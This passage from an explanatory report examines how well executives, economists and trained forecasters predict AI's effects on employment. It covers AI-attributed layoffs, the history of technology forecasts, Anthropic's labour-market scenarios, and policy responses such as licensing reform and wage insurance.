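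The tendency to project current conditions forward may be more relevant. McKinsey's respondents raised their forecast of job cuts even though far fewer organisations had reported cuts than had expected them. They may have been extrapolating from AI's rapid progress rather than from their own experience of its effect on staff. The higher forecast could also be a reasonable response to the spread of AI agents, and it does not show that executives overestimate the technology itself. Forecasting specialists have tended to underestimate AI's progress.

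### Selling AI and pleasing investors

Several of the boldest forecasts came from people who were selling the technology. John Snyder, whose company made automation equipment, said automation was eliminating 40,000 jobs a week. Musk was selling cars whose value would rise if they could become taxis. The heads of AI companies benefit if employers believe AI can do their employees' work, although warnings of mass unemployment may also lead governments to regulate or tax AI companies. But a commercial interest doesn't determine what someone predicts, since Peter McCrory and Dario Amodei disagree about jobs although both work for Anthropic.

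Executives also have reasons to exaggerate how much they use AI. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examined Chinese companies that talked a lot about AI before 2022 but invested little in it. After ChatGPT's release, these companies talked about AI even more and invested less, relative to others in their industry. The finding concerns what companies say they are doing, so it casts doubt on their claims of adoption more directly than on their forecasts.

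Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because executives also miss in surveys where they have little to gain. The McKinsey and New York Fed respondents were anonymous and still expected too many AI-related cuts. Barrero found similar overconfidence at privately held and publicly traded companies, although managers at publicly traded ones have more reason to impress investors.

A motive also doesn't show that a forecast is false. Amodei had an obvious interest in predicting that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, and he was about right for his own company. What a motive does is make the statement less informative. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI will soon do most of a certain job. If an executive would predict this whether or not it was true, hearing the prediction leaves the chance at 30 percent. If another executive would predict it 80 percent of the time when it was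 true and 20 percent of the time when it was not, the chance rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 percent

The first executive's prediction should simply be ignored. Treating it as evidence that the opposite will happen would be a mistake.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts it made for other reasons. The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the reasons employers give for cuts. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 55,000 American job cuts to AI, or 4.5 percent of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) reported in August that the 2026 count had already reached 112,000, and that AI was the reason employers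 gave most often in July, for the fifth month in a row.

American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so 112,000 is about 1 percent of the seven-month total. The Irish Times also reports that weekly new claims for unemployment benefits fell in July to their lowest level since 1969.

Even when a company names AI sincerely, it may not mean that AI has taken over the work.

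| Company | Job cuts | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, September 2025 | 4,000 in customer support | AI agents took over part of the work |
| Meta, January 2026 | 1,000 in its virtual-reality "metaverse" division | Money moved to AI devices |
| Autodesk, January 2026 | 1,000, mostly in sales | Money moved to AI |
| Block, February 2026 | 4,000 | Its co-founder said a smaller team with AI tools could do more |
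| Atlassian, March 2026 | 1,600 | The savings would help pay for AI investment |

Only Salesforce and Block said that AI let them do the work with fewer people. Salesforce's claim is more credible because, according to an expert cited in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, customer support is close to what AI can already do. Meta, Autodesk and Atlassian cut jobs partly to free up money for AI, so their layoffs are poor evidence of what it can do.

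Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first linked the company's job cuts to AI and later blamed over-hiring and too many layers of management, according to Quartz. The research firm Forrester, quoted in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*, says many companies that announce AI layoffs have no tested AI system ready to do the work.

The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some firms present layoffs as good news to avoid admitting mistakes such as past over-hiring, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Firms may also hope to raise their share price, but a Financial Times analysis, published in The Irish Times, found that shares rose the day after fewer than half of the past year's AI-related layoff announcements. Over the following 30 trading days, these companies' shares did almost 10 percent worse than the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies.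 Many were software firms whose shares investors were already selling, so the layoffs may not have caused the fall.

Productivity figures don't settle whether AI is replacing workers. Oxford Economics argues that output per worker should be growing faster if AI were replacing many people. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculates that American productivity rose by 2.7 percent in 2025 and attributes this to AI's benefits starting to appear. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that the researcher Mark Ma found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity, but did find one between layoffs tied to AI announcements and productivity. AI may have been doing the work, but a company can also raise output per worker for a while just by cutting staff faster than its sales fall.

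*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) is similarly cautious about companies' headcounts, which can't isolate AI's effect without data on job advertisements and on where workers go next. Employers could help by being more specific in their layoff plans, which Challenger and the data company Lightcast say should name the work AI changes (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

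The evidence suggests that AI washing is common, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how common. If some of the organisations that reported AI-related cuts to McKinsey made them for other reasons, the forecast was even further off than it looked. But it could also have been closer than it looked, because a company may not notice or mention the people it never hired. Lisa Simon, chief economist at Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that she doubts the big layoff announcements but thinks AI is making it easier for companies to hire less.

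### When executives deserve more weight

Executives decide whom to hire, so they may cut jobs because of what they believe about AI, even when they are wrong. Built In reports that 60 percent of the more than 1,000 executives in one survey said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI's benefits. That is far above the share of organisations reporting cuts to McKinsey, so many of the reductions were probably small or the sample was unusual. Forrester's Kate Leggett sees more boards ordering managers to automate large parts of customer service. Customer service workers have reason to take such orders seriously even before the software has proved itself.

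Executives also know things that outsiders don't, such as unannounced budgets and reorganisations, and the heads of AI companies use new models before the public does. This helps explain why Altman and Amodei were right to expect rapid progress when many professional forecasters expected less.

Executives' forecasts deserve the most weight when they concern their own company, cover a short period and predict something the company measures regularly. CFOs' forecasts of next year's wages and prices meet all three conditions and have been accurate on average. The McKinsey respondents also forecast for their own organisations over a single year, but they did badly because AI's effect on employment was unfamiliar. Musk's robotaxi forecast failed for a similar reason. Forecasts are also more reliable when the executive controls the outcome, as Sebastian Siemiatkowski did when he could shrink Klarna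 by refusing to hire. Even then, a single company's forecast needs a wide margin of error, as the 18-point errors in Barrero's survey show.

### Whether economists or trained forecasters do better

Nobody has yet compared the accuracy of executives, economists and trained forecasters on the same questions about AI and jobs. The closest test left out executives. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including subject specialists and "superforecasters" with proven records of accuracy, about AI and other risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the specialists and superforecasters did equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

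Karger and colleagues have since gathered forecasts about work from economists and superforecasters. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, collects forecasts of American employment. Its forecasters, who include volunteers without special training, can update their answers at any time.

| Forecasters | Forecast for the United States | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | AI reduces employment at their companies by 1.2 percent | Around the end of 2028 |
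| Economists | 61.0 percent of adults in the labour force | Start of 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 62.0 percent of adults in the labour force | Start of 2030 |
| Metaculus | Total employment 0.5 percent lower | 2030 |
| Metaculus | Total employment 4 percent lower | 2035 |

Executives' anonymous forecasts and economists' forecasts measure different things, but all of them imply modest changes this decade. The executives' forecasts are therefore much closer to the economists' than to Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment. Newspapers report the boldest public statements, which can make executives as a group look more extreme than they are.

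The groups differ more about the 2030s. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that when the hub opened, its forecasters expected employment to fall by about 3 percent by 2035, while the latest official projections implied growth of about 3 percent. The forecasters expected a fall of 17.2 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. They departed from the exposure scores where they thought the scores would be misleading. For example, they expected only a mild decline in teaching jobs, because parents want human teachers, but expected losses in warehouse jobs as robots improve.

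Early evidence on participation slightly favours the economists. The rate was already below the superforecasters' figure in November 2026, so it would now have to rise slightly for their forecast to be right. However, the fall may have little to do with AI.

Economists and trained forecasters have an advantage over executives in their methods. Karger and colleagues' participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey, saw historical data and explained their reasoning. They also gave ranges, which were wide when they considered very rapid AI progress. In that case, the economists' combined range for labor force participation in 2050 was 45 to 65 percent. Nobody can yet tell whether those ranges are wide enough, but the participants were far less confident than the CFOs who forecast the stock market.

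Someone who trusts the heads of AI companies about the technology can still use the economists' forecast of its effects, by assuming the survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the economists expected labour force participation of about 59 percent at the start of 2030, or roughly 7 million fewer people in the labour force than at November 2026's rate. They gave the scenario only a 14 percent probability, but they answered by February 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI.

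## The argument that the future of work cannot be fully foreseen

Some writers think that even a better forecaster could not fully foresee the future of work, because it depends on knowledge nobody has yet. The philosopher Karl Popper and the economists Friedrich Hayek and Nathan Rosenberg developed the main parts of this argument in the twentieth century. In 2023 Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, made a similar argument about AI, jobs and skills.

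### Popper, Hayek and Rosenberg

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Someone who could describe a future invention in full would already have invented it. For example, an economist in 1960 could not have listed everything a web developer needs to know without first inventing the web.

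Popper thought some social forecasting was still possible. In his view, economists could predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about knowledge that already exists but is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which boats are leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is unreliable. No central office can collect all of this knowledge, much of which never enters any statistics. Prices convey some of it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. By the same reasoning, someone forecasting AI's effect on bookkeepers would have to know what thousands of firms and their clients will find worth paying for. The argument is weaker where a few institutions make the decisions. For example, Medicare's rule that a physician must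 make the final reading of a scan is public and greatly affects radiologists' jobs.

Rosenberg showed in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that even inventors misjudge what their inventions are for. Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use radio mainly where wires could not reach, such as between ships, and did not foresee broadcasting. Lawyers at Bell Labs at first saw no reason to patent the laser, because light had never mattered to the telephone business. Laser light in glass fibres now carries most long-distance communication. Nobody could have predicted this from the laser alone, because suitable fibre did not exist until about ten years later. A forecaster who knows exactly what a technology can do today may still not know what people will use it for.

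### Missing words and learning by doing

Thierer argues that forecasters often lack the words for future jobs. Glassdoor's list of the best American jobs of 2022 included full-stack engineer, data scientist and machine learning engineer. Thierer suggests that an economist in 1980 might have thought a full-stack engineer drove trains. He also looked through a long 1969 BLS report on future labour needs and found no mention of the jobs that would create the digital revolution.

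The lack of words for future jobs probably mattered less than Thierer suggests. BLS career handbooks of the 1960s already had entries for computer programmers. Someone who advised a student in 1980 to learn programming would have given good advice even without knowing the term "full-stack engineer."

Thierer also argues that people learn new skills largely by using a new technology. He cites James Bessen, who ran a desktop-publishing business in the early 1980s and found that classrooms could teach little of what the work required. If so, nobody could have written the right course in advance. But Thierer also cites a study of computer-controlled machine tools, which found that as the tools spread from the 1970s, total employment rose, workers in the affected industries went back to school, and relevant degree programmes expanded. Colleges can therefore follow soon after a technology arrives,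 even if they cannot teach the skills beforehand.

Thierer's favourite example is the people who did calculations by hand for companies and the space programme. Electronic machines took over their work, and he says these people then built better machines and helped create the computer industry. Some did move into computing. Dorothy Vaughan, who supervised a group of them at a NASA research centre, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues. But Thierer gives no figures for how many found such work, and the industry's later success doesn't show that its jobs went to the people computers had displaced.

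### Job titles added since 1940

The best evidence on new work comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles the Census Bureau had added to its records since 1940. Thierer quotes an earlier figure of 63 percent.

The titles come from an index of about 35,000 job titles that census staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. When staff keep meeting a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared each edition with the one before and discarded titles that only reworded existing ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

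The Census Bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so the researchers had to estimate it. They assumed that the workers in an occupation are spread evenly across its titles. If 150 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 75 percent of its workers as doing new work. If new titles had only half as many workers each as old ones, the true share would be

(150 × 0.5) / (150 × 0.5 + 50 × 1) = 60 percent

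The bureau also rarely removes old titles, so the index includes some that hardly anyone still holds. This creates an error in the opposite direction, making the share of new titles look too small. The 60 percent figure is therefore rough.

A new title also doesn't necessarily mean a new kind of work. The bureau added "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010, though people had done both jobs long before.

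The estimate covers 78 years, much longer than most people need to plan for. If new titles had appeared at a steady rate, the share of workers in old titles would have shrunk by about 11 percent every ten years (0.89^7.8 ≈ 0.4). At that rate, roughly eight or nine in ten workers a decade from now will have a title that already exists. The lack of names for future jobs is therefore a serious problem for someone predicting the jobs of 2100, but a fairly small one for a student choosing a degree.

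Autor and colleagues also found that where new work appears is partly predictable. They compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations to separate inventions that improve what an occupation produces from those that do its tasks. An invention for strengthening fingernails, patented in 1999, improves what nail technicians can offer, while an automatic mail-processing machine, patented in 1976, does the work of mail handlers. New job titles appeared in occupations where many inventions improved the product. Inventions that do workers' tasks reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. Growing demand from particular age groups also created new work, especially in personal services.

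The 60 percent figure makes the history look more reassuring than it is. Automation's job-reducing effect seems to have grown since 1980, while the job-creating effect of other inventions has not. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices, with mid-level pay. Since then, people without a degree have found new work mostly in low-paid personal and health services.

### A third of technology forecasts succeeded

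In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, reviewed old technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055. According to Thierer, 33 percent succeeded. The rate was 35 percent for short-term forecasts and 27 percent for long-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than most, but fewer than 40 percent succeeded.

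A success rate of one in three is better than it sounds, because a forecast had to get the date nearly right. According to *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up study, the event had to happen within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the forecast date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event took place between 1997 and 2003.

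The 2012 review found that forecasts were generally more accurate than uninformed guesses. The Obama administration concluded from it that forecasts beyond ten years were "rarely better than coin-flips", but a coin flip is the wrong baseline for a date. If an event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 30 years, someone who guesses the date at random, with three years' leeway on either side, will be right only 19 percent of the time.

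The rule also understates the advantage of short-term forecasts, which succeeded more often even though they had to be far more precise. A two-year forecast had to be right to within about seven months, while a 20-year forecast could be off by six years.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed a smaller set of forecasts from an earlier stage of the same research. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate dates. This fits executives' forecasts about driverless taxis, which were right that the taxis would come but badly wrong about when.

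Computing has been unusually predictable at times. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Computing power was already growing steadily and its cost was falling, trends that forecasters could extend. The forecasts were also easier to get right because most had a third of a century to come true.

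In Mullins's 2018 study of forecasts made ten or more years ahead in six fields, forecasts of the economy were the least accurate. This supports a narrower version of the argument, that forecasters can often predict roughly what computers will be able to do but are much less able to predict how the economy will use them.

### Where the argument goes too far

Forecasters can predict that an occupation will shrink without knowing which new jobs will appear. Employers correctly expected fewer data entry clerks, and BLS correctly projected a fall in the number of telemarketers. Someone deciding whether to train for a declining occupation can use such a forecast.

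Some causes of future employment can also be observed now. Everyone who will be 75 in 2046 is already 55, so demand for old-age care is much easier to forecast than demand for a new kind of software. Chief financial officers have forecast wages and prices well on average over short horizons. These forecasts are compatible with Popper's argument because they depend little on knowledge that does not yet exist.

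The argument also weakens the optimism of people who make it, because if nobody can foresee the future of work, they cannot be confident that enough new work will appear. Thierer says the future is as uncertain as ever, but he also expects people to keep finding new work because human wants are infinite. He quotes a report by MIT researchers which forecasts that rich countries will have more job openings than workers for the next two decades.

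Thierer could reply that history is a guide even when the details are unknown. An insurer expects some houses to burn down each year without knowing which ones. This is a reasonable defence, but the insurer has records of millions of houses, and the history of automation offers only a handful of comparable cases. Thierer lists about five, from steam power to computer-controlled machine tools. A common rule of thumb says that after *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance of another success is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With five cases, that gives

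6 / 7 ≈ 86 percent

Even that figure depends on the assumption that AI resembles the earlier technologies. In the past, machines took over particular tasks and people moved to new ones that the machines could not do. AI systems that learn a wide range of tasks may be able to do much of the new work as soon as it appears, which would give employers less reason to hire people for it. Prompt engineering is a small example, since better models soon made much of that new skill unnecessary.

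### Anthropic's three scenarios

A planner who doubts any single forecast can use scenarios, which describe several possible futures that follow from stated assumptions. In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American labour market. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe the model behind them in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities.

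The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent do knowledge work, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI can affect only their tasks. The top four rows of the table are assumptions about the start of 2030, and the remaining rows are results.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
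| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Jobs in knowledge work, since mid-2026 | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
| Pay in knowledge work, compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
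| Pay in other work, compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

A simplified calculation gives nearly the same loss of knowledge jobs in the extreme scenario as the full model. Of every 100 units of work that people do, about 62 are knowledge work. AI automates 27 of them (0.30 × 0.90), which leaves 35 units of knowledge work and 38 of other work. If all workers spread out over the remaining 73 units, knowledge work has 48 percent of the jobs instead of 62, a fall of a little over a fifth. The calculation assumes that demand for the remaining work grows enough to employ everyone. Unemployment is high in the full model mainly because people take a long time to move between knowledge work and other work. In normal times,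 only about one in seven people who find a job make such a move.

In the model, the disagreement over new work is about the number of new tasks relative to automated ones. According to estimates that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous as automated ones from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario continues the later pattern, and the extreme one assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. Someone who shares Thierer's optimism can therefore state how much new work they expect, and others can check that estimate.

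The results also depend heavily on things other than AI, such as how quickly pay in knowledge work adjusts. If it adjusts immediately, unemployment in the extreme scenario is only 3.1 percent, but that pay is 42 percent lower than it would be without AI. With the same technology but very slow adjustment, unemployment is 15.2 percent and pay ends up slightly higher than without AI.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, written for the public, reports objections from economists who reviewed the model. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes that were already visible. The model leaves out recessions, government responses and rapid progress in robotics. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*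 (2026) adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres. The omission of robotics matters most for career advice, because the large pay rises outside knowledge work depend on machines not learning to do that work too.

### Signs to watch for

Scenarios are more useful when planners decide in advance what evidence would favour each one. A committee of the US National Academies criticised the limited attention to such "signposts" in one technology forecast. Korinek and colleagues choose assumptions that researchers can measure, such as the share of work people do with AI. In their model, this share follows an S-shaped curve from mid-2026 to 2030, so researchers can calculate its value at any point in that period.

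| Share of work tasks done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6 percent | 5.3 percent | 12 percent |
| Start of 2030 | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |

The scenarios will still be hard to tell apart in mid-2027, because they differ by less than the likely error of any measurement. The extreme scenario should stand out clearly by mid-2028. The starting figure is also uncertain, because Korinek and colleagues based it partly on records of how people use Claude and partly on their own judgement of how far surveys of firms overstate AI use.

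Today's low unemployment can't show which scenario is right either, because the scenarios differ little until after 2027. Colleges and governments can check these figures every year and change their plans gradually. Committing in 2026 to the substantial scenario, simply because it is the middle one, would mean relying on a single forecast again.

### Choosing a plan that works in several futures

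Planners can also look for a choice that does reasonably well in every scenario. Suppose a college has 300 training places and can use them for an office course, a skilled-trade course, or an even split between the two. The table uses invented numbers to show how many students would find work in their field.

| Plan | AI changes little | AI automates much office work | Robots automate much trade work | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
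|---|---|---|---|---|
| All office | 270 | 120 | 240 | 160 |
| All trade | 240 | 280 | 110 | 130 |
| Half of each | 255 | 200 | 175 | 80 |

The last column gives each plan's largest shortfall from the best plan for the same future. If AI automates office work, for example, the all-office plan places 120 students when the trade plan would have placed 280, a shortfall of 160. The mixed plan is never the best, but its largest shortfall is smaller than any other plan's, so a cautious college might choose it.

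The choice depends on which futures the college considers. If the college leaves out robots, as Anthropic's scenarios do, the trade plan's largest shortfall is only 30, and that plan looks clearly best. Planners who use scenarios don't have to pick one future, but they can still leave out the one that happens.

### Fewer barriers or more support

Thierer concludes that governments should mainly remove barriers that keep people from changing jobs, moving and starting businesses. He focuses on occupational licensing, which requires people to get official permission to do certain jobs. He cites an Obama administration report which found that licensing raises prices by roughly 3 to 16 percent and makes it harder to work in another state. One advantage of removing these barriers is that nobody has to predict which jobs will grow. It would also help in Anthropic's scenarios, where programmers and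 call-centre agents may have to become electricians or nurses, jobs that usually require a licence in the United States. But some licensing rules protect the public, so the benefits depend on which ones a government removes.

Thierer accepts that governments will always need to provide some unemployment assistance, and he supports apprenticeships and more flexible courses at community colleges. But he distrusts programmes that choose particular skills for displaced workers. A government audit in 2019 found that 44 of the 47 federal employment and training programmes overlapped with at least one other. The same year, White House economists concluded that government training, apart from apprenticeships, was largely ineffective.

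Some training programmes have worked. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that train people for jobs in particular local industries, and found substantial gains in earnings. These programmes choose specific skills, which Thierer thinks governments do badly, but they work closely with employers who are hiring now, so the programmes don't need a ten-year forecast.

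Supporters of more public help argue that making it easier to change jobs is not enough if AI displaces people quickly. Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10 to 20 percent less than before. In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers' share of income falls from about 60 percent today to 45 percent, so their total earnings are about what they would have been without AI. Keeping knowledge workers' income at its no-AI level would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off. Korinek and colleagues point out that such compensation mostly didn't happen when Chinese imports eliminated many jobs in some American regions.

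Governments can tie that spending to measured unemployment instead of a forecast. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes Anthropic's policy proposals, which set out different measures for three levels of unemployment and depend on better economic statistics. The United States already lengthens unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes certain thresholds. A government preparing for AI would also need to watch pay, because if pay adjusts immediately, it can fall sharply while unemployment stays low.

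Thierer also worries that generous support could discourage displaced people from looking for new work. Wage insurance reduces that risk because it goes only to people who have taken a new job, and pays part of the difference if their new wage is lower than their old one. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and found that those who qualified were more likely to be working again during the first years.
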